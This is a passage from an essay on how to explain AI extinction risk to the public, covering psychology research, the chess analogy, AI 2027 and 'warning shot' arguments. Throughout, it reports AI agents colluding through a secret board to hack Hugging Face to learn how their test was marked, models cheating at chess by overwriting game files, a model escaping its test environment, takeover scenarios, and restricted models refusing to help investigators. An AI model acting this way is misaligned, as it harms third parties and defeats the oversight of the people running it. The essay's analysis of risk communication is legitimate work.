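Some evidence suggests that the error affects what people want done. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that Americans thought the coronavirus spread roughly linearly, and that correcting this increased their support for social distancing. According to *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, the help was simply to have participants work through extra steps of arithmetic instead of jumping straight to the final number.

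This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain AI risk. If people underestimate growth and a few lines of arithmetic help, the obvious response is to show them the arithmetic rather than change the subject to jobs and children. But it is unclear how far the result carries over to AI. In March 2020, people already believed that the virus could kill and only had to learn how soon there would be many more cases. A listener who accepts that AI agents will do three-week tasks in two years still has no reason to think that this is dangerous.

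A low guess is also not always a mistake. The students' numbers came from a formula, so there was a right answer. Real growth usually runs into limits, and Schonger and Sele note that a curve that levels off may be a better model in the long run. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and AI developers could run short of electricity, chips or money. Someone who doubts that the doubling will last for two more years may therefore be making a reasonable forecast. The experiments show that people are bad at continuing an exponential series, but not that this doubling will continue.

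### No personal point of reference

The third barrier is what psychologists call the self-reference effect. In the founding experiment, which Rogers and two colleagues published in 1977, students answered one question about each adjective in a list. The question was about how the word looked or sounded, what it meant, or whether it described the student. In a surprise test afterwards, the students were best at recalling the words they had been asked to compare with themselves.

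Trippenbach and colleagues infer from this research that people do not engage easily with dangers outside their own experience. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and nothing in a listener's life resembles some of the scenarios, such as swarms of tiny machines taking people apart molecule by molecule.

This seems right as a description, but Rogers measured memory for adjectives, and people have little trouble remembering a warning that AI could kill everyone. The finding fits how readily people think of a risk better than whether they believe in it. Memories of being laid off or of a worrying conversation with a child come up often, and may influence what a person thinks about when voting. A scenario unconnected to daily life may not come to mind, even if the person would agree with it when asked.

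It is also odd to say that extinction lacks personal relevance, because a catastrophe that kills everyone kills the listener too. The listener instead lacks an experience that would help them imagine it. An example from Trippenbach and colleagues suggests that this experience need not be first-hand. They say that parents can easily imagine the suicide of a child, though very few have been through it. They explain this by adding the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

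If people judge a risk by how easily they can imagine it, a good example might overcome the barrier. Gradual disempowerment would have an advantage over a war with machines because it is more familiar, though less dramatic. Most adults have dealt with a bank or government office where nobody could explain a decision, and it is a fairly small step to imagine that nobody could change it either.

### Earlier predictions of doom

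Another obstacle is that people without a technical background may doubt warnings about AI because they have heard similar warnings about other dangers. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a writer on politics recalls hiding under a school desk in nuclear drills and doubting that he would reach his tenth birthday. In the 1980s he heard about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block the sun and cause a worldwide famine, and then about climate change, whose deadline seemed to keep moving. After all this, he was a little sceptical when scientists began to say that AI would wipe out the human race within a decade.

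Friends and family told Noah Wilson, who campaigns for more public awareness of AI risk, that people always expect new technology to cause catastrophes and that "each time it doesn't happen". He found that some of them became less sceptical when he replied that no law of physics or biology guarantees that humans will survive. Pointing out that people had reduced the danger from nuclear technology because they were worried about it also helped.

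Past false alarms are a reason for doubt, but how strong a reason depends on how confident the earlier warnings were. Suppose five independent warnings each gave a 10% chance of disaster, and all five figures were correct. The chance of getting through all five unharmed would be 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so five false alarms would be very little evidence about whether the forecasters were any good. If they had each claimed to be 90% sure, the chance of five false alarms would be only 1 in 100,000 if their figures were correct, so it would be sensible to stop listening to them. Hubinger's "over 10%" for the next decade is closer to the first case, while statements that a superintelligence *will* kill everyone are closer to the second.

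Nobody can look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so people will have seen only false alarms, however many of the dangers were real. Listeners therefore can't use a forecaster's record, as they usually would, to judge whether such a warning is true or false, and have to look at the reasons for it instead.

The writer in The American Conservative came to a similar conclusion. By the end of his article he took the danger more seriously, partly because so many people who knew more than he did were worried. But he wanted scientists to be "much more specific about the dangers they see", since after the pandemic people would not just take their word for it. Trippenbach and colleagues would give him a message about employment, but he was asking for a better explanation of extinction. He might well find a warning about jobs just as familiar, since people have often predicted that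 machines would put everyone out of work.

### Films that make the idea familiar but mark it as fiction

The other obstacle is that most people first came across the idea in a film. Trippenbach and colleagues list *The Matrix*, *Terminator*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina*. They think such stories help the public imagine losing control of machines, which would otherwise be very abstract. But the stories also feature heroes and killer robots, so audiences may associate AI takeover with superhero villains rather than with subjects that governments discuss.

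So the films supply the wrong point of reference, because the danger that listeners immediately picture is one that screenwriters made up. Wilson found it hard to get people to treat catastrophic risks as anything other than "far-fetched science fiction". Even the writer in The American Conservative, who ended up fairly worried, felt the need to say that Terminators are not yet hunting us.

The films may also mislead people about why an AI system would do harm. A film needs a villain, and the easiest way to make a machine villainous is to have it hate people or want to be free. Wilson's friends and family often objected that AI is just a machine without desires, so it would have no reason to become malicious. This is a good objection to a film's plot, but July's agents did not need malice to break into Hugging Face. Wilson had some success when he explained that a system can cause harm by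 pursuing a goal too literally, or by gathering resources that would help with almost any goal.

All of this is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Wilson describes his conversations as anecdotal, and Trippenbach and colleagues offer no experiment comparing people who have seen such films with people who haven't. People who find the argument weak may well mention *Terminator* as a quick way of saying so, in which case the film would not be the cause of their doubts.

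### Why *The Day After* worked

The television drama *The Day After* is an obvious counterexample to this view. It aired in the United States in November 1983 and depicted a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. It was fictional, full of death, and about something that had never happened. Yet Trippenbach and colleagues count it as a success that affected both public opinion and policy on nuclear weapons.

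They argue in a footnote that nuclear war was still close to lived experience in 1983, even though a full nuclear war had never taken place. Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities, and schoolchildren had seen the pictures. Many millions of people also remembered the Second World War, when bombing burned down cities across Europe and Asia. Campaigners could therefore use the self-reference effect, whereas people warning about AI have no comparable experience to draw on.

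This could be true, although few of the American viewers had been in a bombed city, and those under about 40 were too young to remember the war. The desk drills described in The American Conservative suggest another source of experience, because children who had practised hiding from the flash had a personal memory to connect with nuclear war.

But the footnote answers only the objection to the third barrier. If reminders of death make people reject a message, a film about the deaths of whole cities should have failed regardless of what its viewers remembered. Its success is some evidence that people can face the idea of mass death when they understand what would cause it, and this fits fairly well with the failed replications.

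A simpler explanation for the difference is that in 1983 people already knew how nuclear weapons would kill them. The missiles existed, two governments had aimed them at each other's cities, and the film only had to show what would happen if they were launched. A film about AI would first have to explain how the machines became dangerous. Warnings about nuclear war could draw on both a memory and a known mechanism, so the comparison doesn't tell us whether the lack of a memory or the lack of a mechanism weakens AI warnings more.

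### Beginning with jobs and children

As a remedy, Trippenbach and colleagues propose starting with harms that people already care about. Their two main themes are jobs and children, which connect to people's own lives and have recent examples in the news. Both themes did better than extinction when the researchers tested messages on Americans. In their survey of five countries, 57% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on employment and 60% about its effect on relationships.

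They still care about the risk of extinction. They hope that public anger over, for example, a chatbot's part in a suicide will lead to laws that require safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Such laws would also be useful against more dangerous systems. They accept that governments might stop at something like age limits for chatbots.

As an illustration, this is how someone who holds this view might tell a stranger about the Hugging Face incident:

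> In July, about 700 AI agents that a company was testing joined in breaking into another company's computers. The people running the test only found out a week after it was over. Employers want to give agents like these the work you do now, and your children may already be talking to AI every evening. Would you let a stranger do either if nobody had checked them first? AI companies should have to pass independent safety tests before they sell us anything.

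A stranger would understand this version immediately and could repeat it. It also conveys that the agents acted without permission and that nobody noticed in time, which both matter for the larger argument. But it leaves out the forecast that made Coxon resign. Someone who heard only this version might support independent testing and still be baffled when a researcher said that AI could kill everyone.

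The examples are also less closely related than they sound. A chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager's despair and an agent that breaks into a computer system fail in different ways, and a test that catches one failure could easily miss the other. The remedy may be a good way to win support for regulation, but it does little to explain how a hack could lead to extinction.

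## The view that the outcome can be predicted without describing how it happens

Trippenbach and colleagues want researchers to talk less about extinction, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want them to talk about it more plainly. Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, and published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They think people who ask exactly how an AI would kill everyone have misunderstood the argument, because it is often possible to know who will win a contest without knowing how.

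*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the book's online supplement, uses the example of Stockfish, a free chess program much stronger than any human. Nobody could predict Stockfish's moves without being at least as good at chess as Stockfish, but anybody can predict that it will win. The supplement argues that the same will be true of AI systems that act in the real world. As a system gets smarter, it becomes harder to predict what it will do, but easier to predict that it will get what it is aiming for.

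If they are right, Coxon's remark that a superintelligence "will be smart enough to kill us" was a reasonable answer, even though it described no mechanism. Soares gave a similar answer in a CNN story carried by Scripps News. He said his worry was "the sort of AI that does not need to take our nukes" because it could start from almost nothing and develop its own weapons.

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares advises people who believe AI is this dangerous to say so loudly and often, even if they work in AI policy. He thinks listeners pick up on how a speaker feels, so they will treat the belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to see the threat as obvious and serious if the speaker does. According to a review of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, people who disagree with this advice think a moderate tone keeps academics,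 companies and governments listening, whereas MIRI thinks the public is sick of cautious messages. The review adds that each side believes its sincere opinion is also the better publicity.

### What supports the chess comparison

Yudkowsky (2008) made this argument long before the book, in *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagined a friend driving him to the airport through a city unfamiliar to Yudkowsky. He could predict that they would arrive without being able to predict a single turn. He had to know that his friend wanted to get him there, could plan well enough to do it, and knew the city. He did not have to know anything about the route, or even where in the city they started.

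A prediction like this has content because it could be wrong, for example if the friend gets lost. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told CNN that claims about extinction must be possible to disprove. The claim that Stockfish will win meets that requirement, and it is easy to test because anyone can play Stockfish again.

Chess ratings also measure how much stronger one player is than another. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts Stockfish's rating at about 3,700 and the human record at 2,882. Under the standard Elo system, a player rated *D* points below an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. At a gap of 818 points, the highest-rated human in history should score about 0.9 points in 100 games, probably from a couple of draws.

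According to the same post, Stockfish has blind spots. In some positions it misses things that are obvious to beginners, but it still beats every human. So an AI system that makes silly mistakes might still be better than people at whatever it takes to defeat them. This is a good reply to people who conclude that AI cannot be dangerous because they have seen a chatbot fail at something easy.

### What may not carry over from chess

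One problem with the chess comparison is that chess ratings are based on a huge number of games, and nobody has played any against a superintelligence. The comparison also assumes that the superintelligent opponent already exists. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport imagines a scientist who worries about the consequences of bringing dinosaurs back to life. The scientist's colleagues would ask why this was about to happen, and Newport thinks people who warn about superintelligence too often skip that question.

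Predicting the outcome also requires knowing the opponent's goal. Stockfish is trying to checkmate the other king, but nobody knows what a misaligned superintelligence would be trying to do. Even if it is good at achieving its goals, people will die only if those goals are incompatible with their survival. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds three explicit premises in the book: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. Chess is evidence for only the first premise, so someone could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about Stockfish and still think that developers will give AI systems acceptable goals.

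A chess game also starts with equal armies. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur rated about 1,100, tested what happens when they are unequal by removing some of Stockfish's pieces. Without a rook, Stockfish still won or drew about 98% of the games. Without its two bishops it won about half, and without its queen it lost nine games out of ten. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* describes an extreme case in which the superintelligence has only a king and pawns, and even a poor player could beat it.

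Early on, an escaped AI might be in a similar position, much cleverer than the people hunting it but still dependent on them for electricity and computers. But titotal admits that the experiment doesn't show what would be equivalent to a missing queen in the real world, where secrecy, new technology and betrayal all help the more intelligent side.

Even in chess, it is hard to predict how much a handicap matters. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates that AlphaZero, another very strong program, would drop from a rating of about 3,500 to about 1,500 if it played without its queen. A player rated 1,500 should score about 91% against one rated 1,100, but when titotal played Stockfish, the result was roughly the reverse. Programmers have since trained a chess engine to play without a queen, so the result also depends on whether the stronger side has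 practised playing with fewer pieces.

Physical limits and delays are another difference. Stockfish can make any legal move at once, but an AI that wanted to build something would have to wait for materials and experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, where they give the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip takes 72 minutes and is only 2.5 times as fast.

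They argue that an AI could shorten the remaining hour as well, by running many tests in parallel, finding quicker ones, or working out the answer from existing data. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule because researchers kept finding better methods. This is a reason to expect shorter delays than a sceptic might assume, but we can't tell from it how short they would be. The genome researchers also had public money and no need to hide. Any delay would give people more time to notice a hostile AI.

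Chess has only one opponent, but according to an article in Understanding AI, many AIs will compete in an economy not too different from today's, so no single one will take over the world. The book's story has only one AI at its level of ability, which the online supplement defends as partly a matter of realism. In July, hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated joined the same attack, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on competition between AI systems. However, those agents were all taking the same test, and systems that belonged to rival companies or countries might have less reason to cooperate.

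Finally, unlike chess, the real world has no set of rules that both sides must follow. Fortune (2025) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told several AI models to beat Stockfish and let them enter their moves through a command line. Some of them cheated by using Stockfish to choose their moves or by overwriting the game's files. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 did this quickly, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it only when prompted. The lack of rules might help a superintelligence, since it could win in ways that nobody had thought to forbid. But people can break the rules too, for example by cutting the power.

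The chess argument shows that if a superintelligence had a goal incompatible with human survival, and did not start with too few resources, it would be reasonable to expect people to lose even if nobody could say how. This is a useful reply to someone who thinks people must be safe because they can't picture the method, but a weak one to someone who doubts either condition. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) lists whether a misaligned AI would win as one of the questions that the book leaves open.

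### The dilemma of detail

A warning about the danger sounds empty if it leaves out the method, but if it describes one, critics can attack every detail. Both objections appear in the CNN story. Soares suggested that an AI might make new life forms in an automated biological laboratory, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggested that it might trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon and also has a doctorate in microbiology, replied that building such a virus would be like assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. He also called it "handwaving" to appeal to an intelligence beyond human understanding.

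Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why did you pick this setup?* that every detail in a story about the future is a chance for the story to be wrong. Their book still includes such a story, about an AI called Sable, because some people find the danger more real when they can imagine a particular path to it. They stress in *Resources for Part II* that the story is not a prediction. A few choices, each plausible in itself, are enough to make the whole path very unlikely.

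Defenders of this view argue that many paths can lead to the same outcome. Suppose the future could take 100 equally likely paths, and 90 of them end in catastrophe. Any one path then has a 1% chance of happening, but the chance of catastrophe is 90%. A critic who rules out one of the catastrophic paths barely lowers that chance.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the number 90, and telling one story does nothing to establish it. Yudkowsky and Soares invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. They say that in their experience such stories depend on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. But the two sides disagree about exactly these points, how easy alignment is and how powerful an AI would be, so a sceptic would not find those stories unrealistic. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their case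 has to rest on the general arguments in the first part of the book, not on the details of the story.

Some objections also affect more routes than others. Khlaaf told CNN that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, which is a problem only for the nuclear route. Xing's other objection was that chemical weapons are rare, even though blueprints for them are freely available online, because laws and policing control the supply of materials. This applies to any route on which an AI has to obtain dangerous materials, so changing a few details would not answer it.

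July's events give some support to the claim that real events contain details nobody would believe in a story. In the spring of 2026, readers would probably have found a scenario contrived if it had hundreds of agents leave each other messages on a secret board and then attack a company that hosts AI models, mainly to find out how their test was being marked. But a forecaster could have expected that agents would sometimes cheat on tests and break rules without guessing any of these details.

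### The conjunction fallacy

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments on what they called the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known experiment, students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then judged whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% of the 142 students chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

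Experts made the same mistake about world events. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional analysts to estimate the probability of an event in the following year. Half of them estimated how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to completely suspend diplomatic relations, and their average was 0.14%. The others estimated how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though their scenario required an invasion as well as the suspension.

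"An AI kills everyone by 2040" is more probable than "an AI persuades a laboratory worker to make a virus and kills everyone with it by 2040", because the second is only one of the ways for the first to happen. But many listeners will find the second more convincing because it includes a cause.

This seems to count against telling scenarios, because they could make people more worried than the evidence warrants. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) discusses errors of this general kind, almost two decades before Yudkowsky and Soares invented Sable. But the experiment shows only that at least one of the two averages was wrong. The analysts who heard about Poland may have estimated too high, or the others may have estimated too low because they couldn't think of a reason for the two countries to break off relations. In the second case, the detail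 about Poland would have supplied a reason that the others had missed. People who dismiss extinction because they can't think of a way for it to happen could be making a similar mistake.

A speaker can describe routes to extinction in detail while limiting how much the detail misleads listeners. One way is to give several routes and say that each is unlikely to happen exactly as described. Another is to ask listeners for the probability of the general outcome only, so that one vivid route does not distort their estimate.

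### AI 2027 and the case for writing it all down

Others who share the worry give as much detail as they can. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Larsen, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and three others published in April 2025. It describes, often month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and ends up with an AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Readers can choose between two endings. In one, the company slows down and builds a system it can control. In the other, it keeps racing, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

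Unlike most warnings, *AI 2027* describes how an AI could go from controlling computers to having physical power. In the ending where the company keeps racing, governments that fear falling behind their rivals let the AI build and run factories and armies, so it doesn't have to hack them. It attacks only once it no longer needs people. A reader who finds this implausible can identify which step they doubt.

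The scenario acknowledges that predicting these events is close to impossible, and compares the exercise to the US military's war games about Taiwan. According to the scenario, writing out the whole story helped its writers notice questions they would otherwise have missed. It also aims to make predictions concrete enough for people to check years later, and invites critics to write scenarios of their own. Its purpose is therefore partly to test its writers' own beliefs, as well as to persuade others. *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) also makes concrete predictions, and Khoja thought these conveyed the pair's view of the world better than "abstract treatises" do.

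Putting dates in a scenario can discredit the warning if the dates turn out to be wrong. If 2027 passes without anything like the events in *AI 2027*, many people will conclude that the danger was imaginary, although a superintelligence that arrives later could be just as dangerous. Scenarios also tend to lack detail where listeners most want it. According to Scripps News, even the most optimistic version in *AI 2040*, a later scenario by Larsen, has machines taking over at some vague point after people have started colonising space.

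The details that make a story easy to follow may not be the most realistic ones. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* that they chose a slow and comprehensible version of events. AI in Context explains in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that its 40-minute video of the story cut parts of the plot and made Sable more like present AI systems. These changes probably helped viewers, but viewers could easily mistake such choices for predictions.

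### Ants, gorillas and paperclips

People who don't want to tell a whole story often use an analogy instead. Three are especially common, and each explains a different part of the argument:

| Analogy | What it explains | Misunderstanding it invites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A construction crew destroys an ant hill | An AI could kill people without hating them | The AI has bulldozers from the start |
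| The fate of gorillas depends on humans | A species can lose power over its future to a more intelligent one | AI is a rival species with an urge to dominate |
| An AI turns the Earth into paperclip factories | An AI with a harmless-sounding goal could want unlimited resources | The danger is a stupid machine that takes an order too literally |

The ant hill analogy is the best of these for someone who expects a film villain. Soares made the same point on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AI systems don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". But construction crews have not wiped out ants, which live almost everywhere. A listener could reasonably conclude that an indifferent AI would kill some people and leave the rest alone. To explain extinction, the speaker has to add that the AI would keep building until people had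 nowhere left to live.

Gorillas are a better comparison for disempowerment than for extinction. They are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide about their forests. The comparison leaves out an advantage that gorillas never had, since humans design AI systems and can test and retrain them while they are still weak. It also makes the process look slow, because humans took many thousands of years to gain this power.

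Bostrom uses a paperclip factory to explain why an AI might acquire resources and resist being switched off. The worry is that training might give an AI a different goal from the one its makers intended. Many people think the story is about a badly worded instruction, and reply that such an intelligent AI would know what its makers meant. It probably would, but knowing this would not make it care. July's agents are a more believable example of this than the paperclip factory, because their goal was as ordinary as a test score.

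None of the three analogies explains what someone asking how a hack could lead to extinction wants to know, which is how an AI that had broken into a computer would get control of anything physical and why people would fail to stop it. The construction crew already has its machines, humans already dominate the gorillas, and the paperclip maker gets its factories without explanation.

### How this view would tell a stranger about the incident

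As an illustration, someone who agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares might put it like this:

> In July, hundreds of AI agents broke into another company's computers during a test, though nobody had told them to. Companies are now racing to build AI that is far smarter than any human, and they don't know how to make it want what we want. I can't tell you how it would beat us, any more than I can tell you how a grandmaster would beat me at chess. But we would lose, and everyone would die. We have to stop them from building it.

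Unlike the version about jobs and children, this one includes the forecast that made Coxon resign, and a stranger would not mistake it for a complaint about poor cybersecurity. It also gives an honest reason for not describing the method. But it barely uses the break-in, except to show that AI agents can do things nobody asked for. The rest of the argument relies on the chess comparison, where the opponent is much stronger than any of July's agents. A stranger who asked what happened to those agents would learn that OpenAI contained them once it found out, and might wonder why people would lose next time.

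## The view that people need a real incident before they believe the warning

Yudkowsky and Soares could make nearly all their argument without mentioning July's break-in. Other people who worry about AI think real incidents are the best way to explain the danger, because most listeners treat a warning as hypothetical until something like it has happened. They use the term *warning shot* for a limited incident that changes people's minds before a larger one happens.

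Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that some AI security experts thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make policymakers act. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania caused no known deaths, but it made many Americans more wary of nuclear power.

If this view is right, someone in Coxon's position should start by describing what OpenAI's agents did. In August, a company that tests messages for clients tried this approach on small groups of Americans.

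### The Engagious focus groups

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups on AI risk, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. The participants were conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial or move a slider on a screen to show how they feel about each part of a message as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences gained or lost their support.

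The message that worked had four parts, in this order:

1. Present problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems: the Hugging Face incident.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe, people using it to gain control over others, and AI threatening humanity by itself.
4. Government measures: the Department of Energy would test AI systems, and companies would have to report worrying incidents and have a "kill switch". The US would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres.

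Engagious expected that speakers who began with people's existing concerns would gain enough credibility to bring up catastrophe. So the script begins with those concerns, as Trippenbach and colleagues would, but then moves on to catastrophe, which they would rather avoid.

In the first round, the script failed to make a catastrophe seem plausible, although participants supported the government measures whether or not they worried about one. Its argument was that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that make the technology, had warned them to. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

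For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that the future problems then no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering. Engagious had not expected to need a real example.

The first round began a week after OpenAI publicly admitted that its agents were responsible. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the episode abruptly changed how researchers and executives understood safety. Most participants in these groups, however, first heard about it from a script, and it began to matter to them only then.

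### What else could explain the change

Engagious changed at least two other things between the rounds. In the new script, it acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction or Hollywood. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Either change could have made people more receptive to what came later in the script.

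Engagious did not use a control group. It could have played the old script to a random half of the August participants and compared them with the other half. Without that comparison, some of the difference between the two rounds could come from two more weeks of news about AI or from differences between the participants.

Engagious does not say how many people took part, and focus groups are usually small. Suppose each round had 16 conservatives, and the number who found the future risks plausible rose from 5 to 11. If the new script had made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about 8% of the time.

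Engagious promises clients that they can proceed "knowing that your message will work", so it was looking for a persuasive message rather than testing a theory of persuasion. It did try an opposing script about how AI would improve health, food production and the economy, and participants found it weak. But that script did not address the Hugging Face story, and an opponent who offered a different explanation of the incident might have done better.

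So the groups give only modest support to the claim that a real incident makes the warning believable, but they are a reason to run a proper experiment. The result for conservatives is at least consistent with some of the public reaction. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, calling the incident "unprecedented and alarming". *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn’t trust AI*, published in the conservative Washington Examiner, predicted that "AI doomers" would use the incident to call for more oversight and conceded that they had a point.

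### Executives as messengers

Warnings from the people who build AI are, oddly, less convincing than a story about their mistakes. Engagious does not explain why conservatives were unmoved by the warnings, but Kahn and Forlini describe a common suspicion that such warnings are marketing, since calling a product dangerous also makes it sound powerful. David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fearmongering" to win regulations that would hurt its smaller competitors.

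The tests provide little evidence about messengers in general, because all three messengers were executives with a financial interest in AI. Nobody compared them with a scientist, a general or an employee who had resigned. The second round did not find a more trusted messenger, because it replaced the appeal to authority with an event.

Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about the companies. It argues that July's incident got attention partly because the laboratories themselves stressed that it mattered. The public had largely ignored or forgotten several similar events:

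- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records.
- In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from its test environment and posted on public web pages without instructions to do so.

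The Mythos case is the most similar to July's, and Anthropic had described it deep inside a 244-page document. The other two had human attackers, so they were less surprising, and they also got less publicity.

Both findings can be true if people respond differently to a forecast than to an admission. When Altman says that future AI could be catastrophic, a listener can suspect him of advertising. It is harder to see what OpenAI gains by admitting that its agents broke in and it failed to notice. The victim had also already reported the attack to the police, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), so people did not have to rely on OpenAI's word alone.

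Even so, some people suspected a stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column by a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, quotes a reader who called the incident "basically a marketing pitch". Lawfare makes a more careful version of this criticism, accepting that OpenAI did not arrange the attack but arguing that the company presented a real failure as proof of how powerful its product was.

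### The case for expecting warning shots to work

July's attack removed a common excuse for ignoring the warning. As Platformer points out, earlier examples of AI systems trying to deceive people or copy themselves came from controlled tests, so a sceptic could say that researchers had set them up. July's attack hit a company outside the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety-testing company Apollo Research, told Kahn and Forlini that the attack had no human in the loop, that nobody had intended it, and that it caused real harm.

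Repeated incidents may persuade people when a single one would not. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge doubted that July's attack alone would lead to regulation, but thought it would have more influence because it came soon after Mythos showed how many weaknesses AI could find in digital infrastructure.

An incident can also affect someone who already knows the arguments. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, someone who works for an AI safety organisation says they had found the argument that AI could cause human extinction intellectually convincing since 2022, but it hadn't felt real. They had even laughed at the idea that an AI would try to escape during an evaluation. After July, they came to see a serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responds. This is one account from an unusual person, but it is clear evidence that someone can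 agree with an argument without taking it seriously.

### The case against relying on them

The blogger Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that whether an incident counts as a warning shot depends on how people interpret it. Everyone can see that an AI did something strange and that no disaster followed, but one person decides that it was a narrow escape and another that the danger was overblown. People similarly treat each nuclear near miss of the Cold War as evidence that nuclear war was never going to start.

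How much an incident changes people's minds also depends on what they believed before. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study, involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, of what would change the views of people who disagreed about AI risk. The most important possible discovery was that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, which would have raised the sceptics' probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

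Multiplying the odds of a catastrophe by about ten is a large change. If a discovery did this for someone who started at 10%, that person would end up at about 53% and be terrified. Someone who started much lower would treat the evidence as equally strong but still think a catastrophe very unlikely.

Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, argues that for an event to serve as a warning, people have to understand beforehand what it would mean. She imagines an AI that controls hospital machines and kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another a bad software update, and by the time investigators find the cause, most people have lost interest. By contrast, the public was ready to understand the Three Mile Island accident because *The China Syndrome*, a film about an accident and cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days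 earlier.

Elmore's hospital story does not match the events of July very well. OpenAI confirmed the cause about a week after the attack ended, so people argued more about what the attack meant than about what had happened.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would not fail in a way that left people time to react, so any disaster that serves as a warning will come from a much weaker AI. People may then draw a lesson about weak AI rather than superintelligence. If terrorists used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

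*Warning shots for AI existential risk* predicts that people will respond to cyberattacks by using more AI, since that is the obvious remedy. The reaction to the July attack on Hugging Face partly fit this prediction. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) treats the incident as a warning to people who defend hospitals, banks and utilities from hackers. More than 40 companies and other organisations formed an alliance to share open AI tools for defence, and Hugging Face's chief executive called for models with fewer restrictions, because restricted ones had refused to help his staff investigate the attack. However, OpenAI also slowed some of its development.

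According to the same analysis, a warning shot should be visceral, meaning that people notice it in their own lives. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, caused queues at petrol stations and panic buying, although the hackers never touched the pipeline's controls. A 2015 attack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but left little impression outside the security profession. July's attack caused neither panic buying nor power cuts, and ordinary people had no way of noticing it.

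### "It was contained"

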